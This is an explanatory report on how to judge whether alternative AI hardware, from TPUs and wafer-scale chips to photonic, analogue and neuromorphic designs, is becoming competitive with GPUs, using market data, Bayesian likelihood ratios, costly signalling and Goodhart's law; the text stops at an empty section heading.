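# Leading indicators that an alternative AI hardware paradigm is becoming competitive

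## AI chips today, the alternatives, and what "competitive" means

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally developed to draw images for video games, and the largest seller of GPUs is Nvidia. Many other companies and laboratories are developing alternative paradigms, meaning AI hardware that differs from the GPU in its architecture or in the physics it uses to compute. A "near" alternative is a digital chip made with ordinary silicon processes but organised differently from a GPU. The best-known example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A "far" alternative computes by other physical means, such as light, or encodes numbers in another way.

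Makers of both kinds often announce that their hardware will soon compete with GPUs, and outsiders can rarely check this at the time. This is why people look for leading indicators, which are observable events that tend to come before a technology becomes competitive and are more likely if it is becoming competitive than if it is not. Judging these events requires knowing roughly what the hardware has to do and what "competitive" means.

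### What an accelerator does

A neural network spends most of its running time on matrix multiplication. Each layer combines a list of numbers *x* with a table of learned numbers *W*, called weights, so that every output is a weighted sum: *y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ. Each term requires one multiplication and one addition. A layer's outputs don't depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of sums at once. Chipmakers quote the resulting speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

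An accelerator has to move a model's weights to its arithmetic units before it can compute with them. Most accelerators keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor. The rate at which data moves between the two is the memory bandwidth, and it has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. A designer can avoid this transfer by keeping the weights in SRAM, memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM is far faster than HBM, but it takes up so much area that a chip of normal size holds little of it.

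Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split them across many. The chips exchange partial results as they work, so the links between them also matter. AMD, the second large GPU maker after Nvidia, sells racks that join 72 GPUs, and Google's current TPU comes in groups of up to 9,216, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

### Training, prefill and decode

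Training sets the weights. The chips compute the model's predictions on a batch of text, work backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight a little. This takes roughly three times the arithmetic of the prediction alone. Training repeats the process over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized for weeks.

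Inference, which means running a trained model, needs only the forward computation, but someone is usually waiting for the result. In the first stage, prefill, the chip reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches for many tokens. In the second stage, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and must read the weights from memory again for each one. Prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic, as training mostly is, while decode is limited by memory bandwidth.

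*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports timings for Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, on a single Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. The weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes and the A100 reads 1.6 terabytes a second, so reading them to produce one token takes at least about 8.4 milliseconds. The measured time per token was 11.9 to 13.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take only 0.04 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time during decode for a single user. Processing a 1,600-token prompt keeps them busy, since the arithmetic would take 69 milliseconds at the rated speed and the measured time was 104.

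The usual remedy for slow decode is batching, in which the chip serves many users at once and reads the weights once for all of them. Batching raises total output and lowers the cost per token, but each user waits longer. It is also limited because the chip must store intermediate results (the "KV cache") for every token of every conversation, and in Llama2-7B these take up half a megabyte per token. With 32 requests at a time, the A100 reached 2,144 tokens a second on short texts but only 553 on long ones.

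### Near alternatives

The TPU arranges its multipliers in a systolic array, a grid through which numbers flow in step. Each multiplier takes a number from its neighbour, multiplies it by a weight it already holds, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum on. This saves energy and silicon area that a more general processor spends on fetching numbers and scheduling work. Amazon's Trainium chips follow a similar plan, and recent GPUs contain smaller units of the same sort, so the difference is one of degree. The TPU's memory is conventional, so the design does little to ease the memory limit on decode. Google's Ironwood TPU performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 7.37 terabytes a second from HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). That is about 626 operations per byte read. Each one-byte weight needs two operations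 per request, so Ironwood would need a batch of about 300 requests before arithmetic became the limit, even leaving the KV cache aside.

Wafer-scale chips aim to speed up both memory access and communication between processors. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras, an American company whose customers include OpenAI, leaves the wafer in one piece, so data that would otherwise pass between separate chips stays on the silicon. Its CS-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM with about 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, the standard GPU of 2023 and 2024. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator and found that the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as an H100 on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. In the paper's modelling of a larger model, with 70 billion weights, the wafer had the best combination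 of speed and energy use at small batch sizes but lost that lead as batches grew. The CS-3 also draws 80% of its rated power when idle, against 20% for the GPUs, so its owner needs steady traffic to see any saving.

Inference chips with on-chip memory apply the same idea to chips of ordinary size. Groq's chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM and, in its original form, no external memory. A compiler (the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip) fixes the timing of every operation in advance, so the chip doesn't need the circuits that a GPU uses to decide this while running. Usami and colleagues tested a rack of 72 Groq cards, for which Llama2-7B was nearly the largest model that would fit. In decode, the rack needed 3 milliseconds per token, about a quarter of the A100's time. In prefill, it took more than 4 seconds to read the prompt that the A100 read in a tenth of a second,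 partly because the software Groq supplied fed it the prompt one token at a time. Once the A100 served more than four requests together, it produced more tokens in total than the 72 cards.

Ma and Patterson think that on-chip memory is no longer enough by itself, because language models outgrew it and both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external memory. The two work at Google, which makes a rival chip, but a 7-billion-weight model nearly fills a full rack, which strongly supports their view. SambaNova, a third American company, took a middle course, with external memory from the start and a grid of units that software can rearrange so that one operation feeds the next directly. In modelling by Golden and colleagues, its chip does well at the large batches where Cerebras's wafer falls behind.

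### Far alternatives

Photonic chips encode numbers in the brightness or phase of light. The light passes through a mesh of tiny optical components whose settings represent the weights, and beams add together where they meet, so a whole matrix multiplication happens in the time light takes to cross the chip. This is meant to reduce the energy and delay per multiplication. But the rest of the computer is electronic and digital, so every input must be converted to light and every output back to bits, which cuts into the savings and reduces precision. Several companies also sell optical links between ordinary digital chips. These may well matter commercially, but the chips they connect still compute electronically.

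Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell in a grid. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on the wire to give the weighted sum from the formula above. The weights stay in place, so the chip avoids the weight movement that dominates decode. The difficulties are noise, slow drift of the stored values, and the converters at the edge of the grid, which can use up much of the energy saved. Rewriting cells is slow and wears some types out, so these chips suit inference better than training.

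Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their units stay inactive until they have received enough input, then send a brief pulse, or spike, to other units. The chip represents information by which units fire and when. Since an inactive unit uses little energy, such a chip can save a lot of energy on tasks where little happens most of the time, such as watching a sensor. Language models offer less opportunity for these savings. Many recent ones contain blocks called experts, 256 of them in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and use only a few for each token, as Ma and Patterson describe. But a GPU can skip the idle experts too, and inside the active ones nearly every number takes part in the calculation. To benefit from neuromorphic hardware, developers have to convert such a model or train a different one, usually with some loss of quality.

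Thermodynamic chips use noise, which other chip designers try to suppress. Heat makes the state of a small circuit fluctuate at random, and an undisturbed circuit visits a state of energy *E* with a probability proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If engineers can set the energies to match a problem, the circuit produces random samples from the desired distribution with almost no computation, whereas a digital chip must calculate them. Extropic and Normal Computing, two American start-ups, pursue versions of this. However, drawing random samples is a very small part of the computation in current language models. The chips would help most with kinds of model that hardly anyone uses at scale yet.

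A near alternative can run existing models once someone has written the software. A far alternative often also needs changes to the models, or at least some tolerance for imprecise arithmetic, which is one reason to expect it to take longer to move from the laboratory to the data centre.

### Four levels of competitiveness

A chip is competitive only for a particular job. In September 2026 EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, and its partners released a benchmark that covers GPUs and chips from Cerebras and Tenstorrent. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) does not name a winner: "The cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." The Groq measurements support this, since the better choice there depends on whether one user is waiting or thirty. A claim that some hardware "beats GPUs" is therefore of little use unless it specifies at what job and for whom. The scale below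 sorts jobs by how much they demand of the hardware. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Demonstration | A physical chip, not a simulation, runs a known neural network with about the accuracy that the network has on a GPU. |
| 2. Paid niche use | Customers pay for the hardware, or for time on it, to get their own work done, and come back for more. |
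| 3. Serving frontier models at scale | The developer of a frontier model answers a substantial share of its users' requests on the chip. |
| 4. Training a frontier model | A developer releases a frontier model whose main training run took place on the chip. |

The second test excludes research grants and purchases for evaluation, because a laboratory buying one machine to study it is weak evidence of demand. The third is based on a share of traffic, because almost any chip can run a large model once for publicity. Google's TPU passes all four tests. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs and rents them to outside customers, including Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

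Groq's first chip reached level 2 but not level 3. The company sold access to open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) through an online service, and customers paid for the speed. Level 3 involves much larger models and many simultaneous users, which the chip's small memory makes difficult. Golden and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion weights, modest by the standards of 2026, needs from 2 to 576 accelerators depending on the type, and Groq's has by far the least memory per chip of the types they compare. Their calculations place it among the best for decode if messages between chips take no time, but not under realistic delays. No frontier developer is known to have moved a substantial share of its traffic to it. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology at the end of 2025, so the idea may yet reach level 3 in Nvidia's own racks. The original chip could not reach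 level 4 because Groq designed it only for inference.

A chip can succeed commercially without reaching level 4. One that only serves models could take a large part of the market without ever training one. The order of the levels still matters when interpreting evidence, because a result at one level is weak evidence about the next and even weaker evidence about the one after that.

### The incumbent and its market

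Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the most detailed public estimates of how AI compute divides among chip designers. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by an H100's. Hindustan Times reports that, by these estimates, Nvidia had 62.5% of the compute that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and China's Huawei 3.2%. Google and Amazon together account for 30%, so near alternatives are already a large part of the market. Nvidia's share has still been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025.

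These figures are rough. The documentation of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly span a factor of about two, and the database covers only the five designers just named, so it leaves out Cerebras and every far alternative. Google's share probably rose in the most recent quarter, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of TPUs through Broadcom, Google's main partner in making them, at 2 million H100-equivalents for July to September 2026, double the quarter before. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has dropped to 39%, from over 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. Those agreements may not all be fulfilled, however, and shipments so far show a much smaller shift.

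Peak operations also leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI has built a second index that includes them, for AI agents that work with long texts. By this measure, Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up about 73% of all installed capacity in mid-2026, compared with 50% by peak operations, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index is also a modeled estimate, and in a test with a real language model, the newest Blackwell chip delivered only about half the predicted output. Still, Nvidia appears stronger in long-context inference on this index than it does by peak operations, largely because the index counts one such chip as equal to eight from the previous generation.

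Any challenger has to compete with GPUs that keep improving. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If a laboratory's prototype is ten times as fast as today's best GPU but takes five years to reach the market, GPUs improving 1.6-fold a year will have caught up by then. If the tenfold lead is in performance per dollar instead, it will shrink to 2.5-fold, which has to make up for the cost of new software and the buyer's risk. GPU progress may slow, because part of the past gain came from using less precise numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to shrink them further.

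Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), and nearly $20 billion of its sales came from the first shipments of its new Rubin systems. Google and Microsoft design their own accelerators, but both already run Rubin racks in their clouds. In-house hardware therefore does not by itself show that a buyer has switched from the incumbent.

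### Compute governance

Researchers on compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a lever for regulating AI, also need early warning, because their tools are designed for countable chips from a few suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for this approach. It argues that compute, unlike data or algorithms, is detectable, excludable (a government can keep chips from someone), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. For now, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Successful far alternatives could weaken each of these four properties of compute. An analogue or photonic chip performs no floating-point operations that a meter could count, very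 efficient hardware would be harder to spot by its power consumption, and some of these designs do not need TSMC's most advanced processes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms by feasibility and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature. For meters built into the chip, it cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years until enough chips carry them. A regulator who wanted such meters to fit a new kind of hardware would have to start five and a half to eight years ahead, when that hardware may still be at level 1.

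## What makes an indicator informative

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The term "leading indicator" comes from the study of business cycles. The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* describes three indexes that the Conference Board, a business association, publishes for the US economy. The series in the leading index generally turn down before the economy peaks and up before it reaches its low point. Coincident series turn at about the same time as the economy, and lagging series turn after a recession or recovery has begun.

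Economists picked such series by their track record. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns screened about 500 of them, kept 71 that had been fairly reliable around past recoveries, and judged 21 the most trustworthy. Some of the chosen series stopped following the cycle in later decades. AI hardware has no comparable record, since only a few near alternatives have reached level 3 and no far alternative is known to have. An observer therefore has to consider how each signal arises as well as count past cases.

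Whether an indicator leads depends on the outcome being predicted. If the outcome is level 3, serving frontier models at scale, a compiler that runs existing models without much extra work is a leading indicator, because developers need one before they can move their traffic to a new chip. The chip's share of the traffic is a coincident indicator. Estimates of how much compute each designer shipped are lagging indicators, because they come out after the quarter has ended. A customer's second purchase coincides with level 2, which is defined by having repeat customers, but it leads level 3.

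An indicator need not be a cause. A falling barometer often comes before a storm but doesn't cause it. Some hardware signals are both. A large order, for example, may reflect good test results, and it also pays for the next chip. The difference matters when someone produces the signal for show. A government grant awarded for prestige still pays engineers, but a flattering benchmark result doesn't improve the chip. A cause can also be a poor indicator, as funding is, because every successful chip needed it but most of the failures had it too.

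An indicator is something that has already happened, though people may disagree about what forecast to draw from it. A company's product roadmap is not an indicator, because it is a forecast by an interested party.

### Signposts and diagnostic evidence

Military planners use a related idea, the signpost, which is an event or the crossing of a threshold that clearly shows an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify which could fail within the planning period, define signposts for those, act to influence whether they fail, and prepare in case they do. For example, the owner of a data centre might assume that GPUs will remain the cheapest way to serve large models for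 five years, and would want to decide in advance which events should cast doubt on this.

A signpost has to be both unambiguous and genuine, but it can be one without the other. Dewar and colleagues imagine a future in which the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. Nobody would have a reason to fake a UN intervention, but even seven in a row would not show conclusively that the change had happened. Technological signposts, which include most signals about AI hardware, have the opposite problem. A demonstration or the delivery of a working system is fairly clear, but easier to misrepresent. Planners also know roughly how long it takes to get from one to the other, so they can even draw up a schedule.

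Dewar and colleagues take their best example from a book by Peter Schwartz about planning at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the market. Shell's planners thought that better relations between the two sides would require reformers in Moscow, and named some candidates, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The appointment was a good signpost because it was public and wasn't made to mislead Shell. However, people like to retell such stories because the predictions came true, and this one doesn't show how many of Shell's other signposts were uninformative.

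The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that technology forecasting is valuable because it reduces surprise, even when its predictions are inaccurate. One method it recommends is "backcasting", which means imagining a disruption and working backwards to what would have to happen first. The glossary of the Council's second report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), defines a signal as any relevant piece of data, such as a large order from Apple for touch screens. A signpost must be important enough to require a decision and clear enough that reasonable people would agree on whether it has happened. "A frontier developer serves a tenth of its requests on photonic chips" would qualify, but "Photonic computing is gaining momentum" would not, because reasonable people could disagree about whether it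 is true. Good signposts are hard to find in practice. The Council reports that a trial forecasting system called Signtific yielded too few signals and signposts to track technologies successfully.

The committee also calls the flow of money, especially venture capital, an important leading indicator. It may be one, but money also flows to technologies that fail, so its value as an indicator depends on how much more often it flows to those that succeed. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls this property of evidence its diagnosticity. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one.

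Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives a procedure for this. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then asks in each cell how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. One invented example is about whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement is uninformative, because he might threaten retaliation or rule it out whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are evidence of retaliation, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning it. A chip company's announcement that it will overtake GPUs is uninformative for the same reason as Saddam's statement, since the company would probably make it whether or not it was true.

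### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight that a piece of evidence deserves. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | success) / P(evidence | failure)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears before success divided by how often it appears before failure. If the ratio is 1, seeing the signal doesn't change the probability of success.

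The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of start-ups with a new kind of AI chip reach level 3 within ten years, and two signals appear at the rates below.

| Signal | Seen before successes | Seen before failures | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success if seen | Chance of success if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large funding round | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | about 11% | about 0.9% |
| Delivered repeat order | 80% | 4% | 20 | about 51% | about 1.1% |

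In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such start-ups, 50 succeed and 950 fail. Large funding rounds go to 45 of the successes and 380 of the failures, so only 45 of the 425 funded companies succeed, or about 11%. Repeat orders go to 40 successes and 38 failures, so 40 of the 78 companies with repeat orders succeed, or about 51%. Large rounds are more common than repeat orders among the successes, but they are a much weaker signal because so many failures also raise them. The absence of a large round is more informative than its presence, because a start-up that never raises one has only one-sixth of the original odds of success.

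The result for the repeat order depends heavily on the 4%, which would be hard to measure. An observer might get that figure from 25 failed companies, one of which had received a repeat order. If one more of the 25 turned out to have received one, the figure would double to 8%, the likelihood ratio would drop to 10, and the chance of success would fall from 51% to about 34%. The prior matters just as much. For a far alternative, a prior of 1% may be fairer than 5%, and a repeat order would then raise the chance of success to only 17%, even with the original 4%.

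### Signals that depend on each other

When a company shows both signals, multiplying their ratios is correct only if, among successes and among failures separately, one signal makes the other no more likely. The combined ratio would then be 2.25 × 20 = 45, which gives a 70% chance of success. But one signal often does make the other more likely. Suppose the company announces its repeat order and investors put in money because of it. The correct ratio for the funding round is then the share of successes with an order that raise money, divided by the share of failures with an order that do. If investors fund 95% of both groups, this ratio is 1, and the chance of success stays at the 51% given by the order alone.

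Several signals provide less evidence when they have a common origin. Ten news articles based on one press release are one piece of evidence. A boom in AI investment can bring money, staff and trial customers to every chip start-up at once, whether its chip works or not. But if a chip does well in an outside laboratory's tests and a customer who has never seen the results orders more of them, the order adds a good deal to the evidence from the tests.

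### Costly signals

A likelihood ratio of 20 needs some explanation of why failures so rarely show the signal, and economists have a standard one. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. He uses "indices" for attributes that applicants can't change, such as age, and "signals" for those they can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education.

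In his numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants are better off without education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and more productive applicants are better off getting *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. Education then perfectly identifies the more productive applicants, although in this example it makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, both would choose the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

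Applied to chips, the argument runs as follows:

1. Firms with weak chips also want to look strong.
2. Some signals cost a firm with a weak chip more than they cost a firm with a strong one.
3. So those signals separate the two kinds of firm.

A start-up that has to raise money every year or two has an obvious reason to make a weak chip look strong. A hyperscaler has less need of outside approval for its own chip, although it may want Nvidia to believe in the chip when the two negotiate prices. Many firms with weak chips don't know their chips are weak, and exaggerate sincerely. This weakens the argument only a little, because a signal that depends on the chip's performance is harder for them to produce whatever they believe.

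An expensive signal is informative when it costs a weak firm more than a strong one. A launch event costs both the same. Delivering a rack to a customer that will run its own models on it is more informative, because a strong firm simply makes a sale, whereas a weak one has to lend engineers, cut the price or take the rack back. A repeat order is even more informative, because the customer has already used the first delivery.

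Outside money can remove this difference. In Spence's example with *y*\* set at 1.5, a less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. If a backer contributes 0.6 towards the cost, the applicant ends up with 1.1, so studying becomes the better choice. If all applicants had such backers, an employer would need to raise the requirement above 1.6 to tell them apart. Similarly, a chip company with rich investors can sell below cost, lend the customer the purchase price, or give the customer warrants to buy its shares. An order of a given size is therefore weaker evidence during an investment boom than when funding is scarce.

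Even when a signal is harder for weak firms to send, it distinguishes strong firms only if they send it, and some stay silent. Google announced its first TPU in 2016, after running the chips in its data centres for more than a year. It had no investors to win over and no outside customers for the chip, and secrecy kept its rivals from learning about it. Customers may also forbid suppliers to disclose an order. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence against a hyperscaler's internal project than against a start-up seeking funding.

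Two other features of Spence's model fit AI hardware imperfectly. His employers see how applicants turn out and correct their beliefs after each round of hiring. People who judge chip companies get few rounds, each lasting years, so a mistaken belief about a signal can last a long time. Spence also assumes that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. This describes a start-up with its first chip quite well, but not Nvidia or Google, which release new generations regularly and would lose credibility if buyers found their claims false. Their statements therefore deserve somewhat more weight, even when they take no money or effort to make.

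Buyers also differ in how much they can find out for themselves. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to employers who can partly assess applicants directly, some better than others. A hyperscaler is an expert buyer because it can run its own models on a test machine, so its order gives outsiders some information about tests they will never see. An order from a customer without such expertise may reflect only the supplier's skill at selling.

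Finally, even a costly signal that accurately reflects a chip's performance can be a poor guide to how the company will do. Untether AI, a Canadian start-up, did well in independent benchmarks but still shut down. Competitiveness also depends on software, price and supply, which a test of the chip doesn't measure.

### Goodhart's law, selective disclosure and survivorship bias

An indicator can become less informative once people rely on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers try to use it for control. Goodhart's law generalizes this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If investors reward repeat orders, struggling companies will look for a friendly customer to place one. In the invented example, suppose this raises the share of failures with a repeat order from 4%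 to 20%. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the chance of success after an order falls from 51% to 17%, although the order looks the same. Patents may already have become less informative for this reason. Many companies rush to patent innovations that may lead nowhere, and the National Research Council cites an estimate that they use less than 2% of the patents they file.

Goodhart's law can also distort chip design. If buyers compare chips by peak operations per second, a designer has reason to devote more silicon to arithmetic units. This raises the peak figure but does little to speed up decoding for a single user, because those units are mostly idle during that task.

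In selective disclosure, a company runs many tests and publishes only the results it likes. This can make a weak chip look competitive without any change to the chip or any false statement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak chip has a 10% chance of beating a GPU on any one test and a strong chip has an 80% chance. If an outsider chooses one test in advance, a win has a likelihood ratio of 8. If each company instead runs 20 independent tests and announces its best result, the weak chip has an 88% chance of at least one win and the strong chip is almost certain to have one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, so a true announcement of a win is almost no evidence that the chip is strong.

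Missing evidence can be informative. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to ask what they should expect to see if a hypothesis were true. If they don't see it, they should ask whether it hasn't happened, can't normally be observed, is being hidden, or hasn't been looked for. If a standard benchmark has ten tests and a company publishes results for only two, the gaps are some evidence that its hardware does poorly on the other eight, but not proof, since a small company may lack the staff to prepare its software for all ten.

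Survivorship bias affects the observer's records because failed companies shut down their websites and are written about less than successful ones. Someone who studies only the successes in the example will find that 90% of them raised a large round and may conclude that funding predicts success. To see how little it predicts, they would also need the 40% figure for failures, which is hard to find. The National Research Council similarly recommends studying technologies that disappointed their creators alongside those that succeeded.

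Its historical example is the steam car. In 1906 a steam-powered car set the land speed record at 127 miles per hour. Steam cars were also quieter than petrol cars, and more people knew how to service them. The petrol engine still won, helped by better oil drilling and mass production. An observer who treated the speed record as a leading indicator would have wrongly predicted that steam would win.

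### Five questions for every signal

These points lead to five questions that apply to any signal about new AI hardware:

1. **Who produces it?** A company has an interest in how its own results look and can choose which ones to release. A customer or testing laboratory is a better source if it has no stake in the company and if it decided what to measure.
2. **What does it cost to fake?** The relevant amount is the extra cost to a firm with a weak chip, after subtracting whatever its investors would pay.
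3. **How often did failures show it?** This is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio and usually the harder half to find. The search has to include companies that closed, were sold cheaply or moved to another product.
4. **How often did successes lack it?** If many did, its absence means little. If almost none did, its absence is strong evidence of failure, even when its presence proves hardly anything.
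5. **How much warning does it give?** A cloud company that is deciding what to buy next year can wait for repeat orders. A regulator who needs five and a half to eight years to get meters built into new chips has to act on weaker evidence. If preparing costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it pays as soon as the probability passes 10%, and in the invented example a funding round alone is enough for that. The National Research Council likewise recommends low warning thresholds for high-impact signals and high thresholds for low-impact ones.

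## Company performance claims before outside testing

The first evidence about a new AI chip usually comes from the company developing it, often years before anyone else can test it. Companies mostly announce peak operations per second, operations per watt, or a speed-up over a named GPU. Even accurate figures can be poor predictors of how the chip will perform in a data centre.

### Peak operations per second

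A designer calculates the peak figure by counting the multipliers on the chip, doubling the count (each does a multiplication and an addition) and multiplying by the number of cycles per second. The calculation doesn't require a working chip. It assumes that every multiplier does useful work in every cycle, so it leaves out utilisation, the share of the peak that a real model achieves. Utilisation is low in decode mainly because the multipliers are waiting for data from memory.

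The figure also depends on precision. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Multipliers for 4-bit numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, but some models lose accuracy when their weights are rounded that coarsely. Some companies also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Figures for the incumbent, Nvidia, need the same care. eeNews Europe's *Optical AI chip startup Neurophos raises $7.2m, joins Silicon Catalyst* gives the peak of Nvidia's H100 as 4,000 trillion operations a second, but the chip reaches that rate only if half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Otherwise, its peak is about half that.

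### Operations per watt

A company's performance figure depends on which parts of the machine it includes. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) notes that some published figures for in-memory chips cover only the memory array and leave out the converters around it, which use a lot of power. The gap between partial and full figures can be just as wide for photonic chips. *Green Light* (2026) lists the power of published components as 1.1 milliwatts for a light detector, 30 for a fast analogue-to-digital converter, 50 for a digital-to-analogue converter, and 140 for the interface to the rest of the computer. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) puts the efficiency of lasers at about 9%, so a watt of light requires roughly 11 watts of electricity.

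*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) models the power of a digital-to-analogue converter as

*P* = *F* × 2ᵇ × *f*

where *b* is the number of bits, *f* the number of conversions per second and *F* a constant for the quality of the converter. Each extra bit doubles the power, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16. The same rule of thumb works for converters in the other direction. With the *Case Study*'s estimate of 50 femtojoules per step at 10 billion samples a second, reading out one 8-bit result takes 256 × 50 femtojoules, or 12.8 picojoules.

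Designers can spread the energy used for conversion over more multiplications by building a larger array. An array with *N* rows and *N* columns needs *N* input conversions and *N* output conversions, but does *N*² multiplications. In a 64 × 64 array, each 8-bit readout serves 64 multiplications and adds 0.2 picojoules to each. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPU uses about as much energy for an entire 4-bit multiplication and addition at its rated peak. In a 1,024 × 1,024 array, the readout adds only 0.0125 picojoules per multiplication. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026), which proposes a photonic design, accepts that converters dominate the power use of many analogue chips but argues that doing many operations at once makes up for this. The arithmetic supports that argument for large arrays, provided that engineers can build them and keep them fully used.

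Even a perfect chip can save only the energy used by the part of the system it replaces. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60 of every 100 joules a system uses, and a new chip does it with one hundredth of the energy. The 60 joules become 0.6 and the other 40 stay, so the same work takes 40.6 joules, an improvement of about 2.5 times. If the new chip's converters add 10 joules, the total is 50.6 and the improvement is only about twofold. For a tenfold improvement, multiplication would have to account for about 91% of the system's original energy use, and the new chip could add no overhead.

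The 60% is close to what Google found in its own data centres. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Active accelerators used 58% of this, host processors and their memory 25%, idle machines kept ready for traffic 10%, and cooling and other data-centre overhead 8%. If the accelerators had used no energy and everything else had stayed the same, the prompt would have used 2.4 times less energy. The real limit on savings is a little higher, because cooler chips need less cooling and faster ones may need fewer hosts. But the 58% also includes the accelerators' memory, so multiplication alone accounts for less.

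### Speed-up over a named GPU

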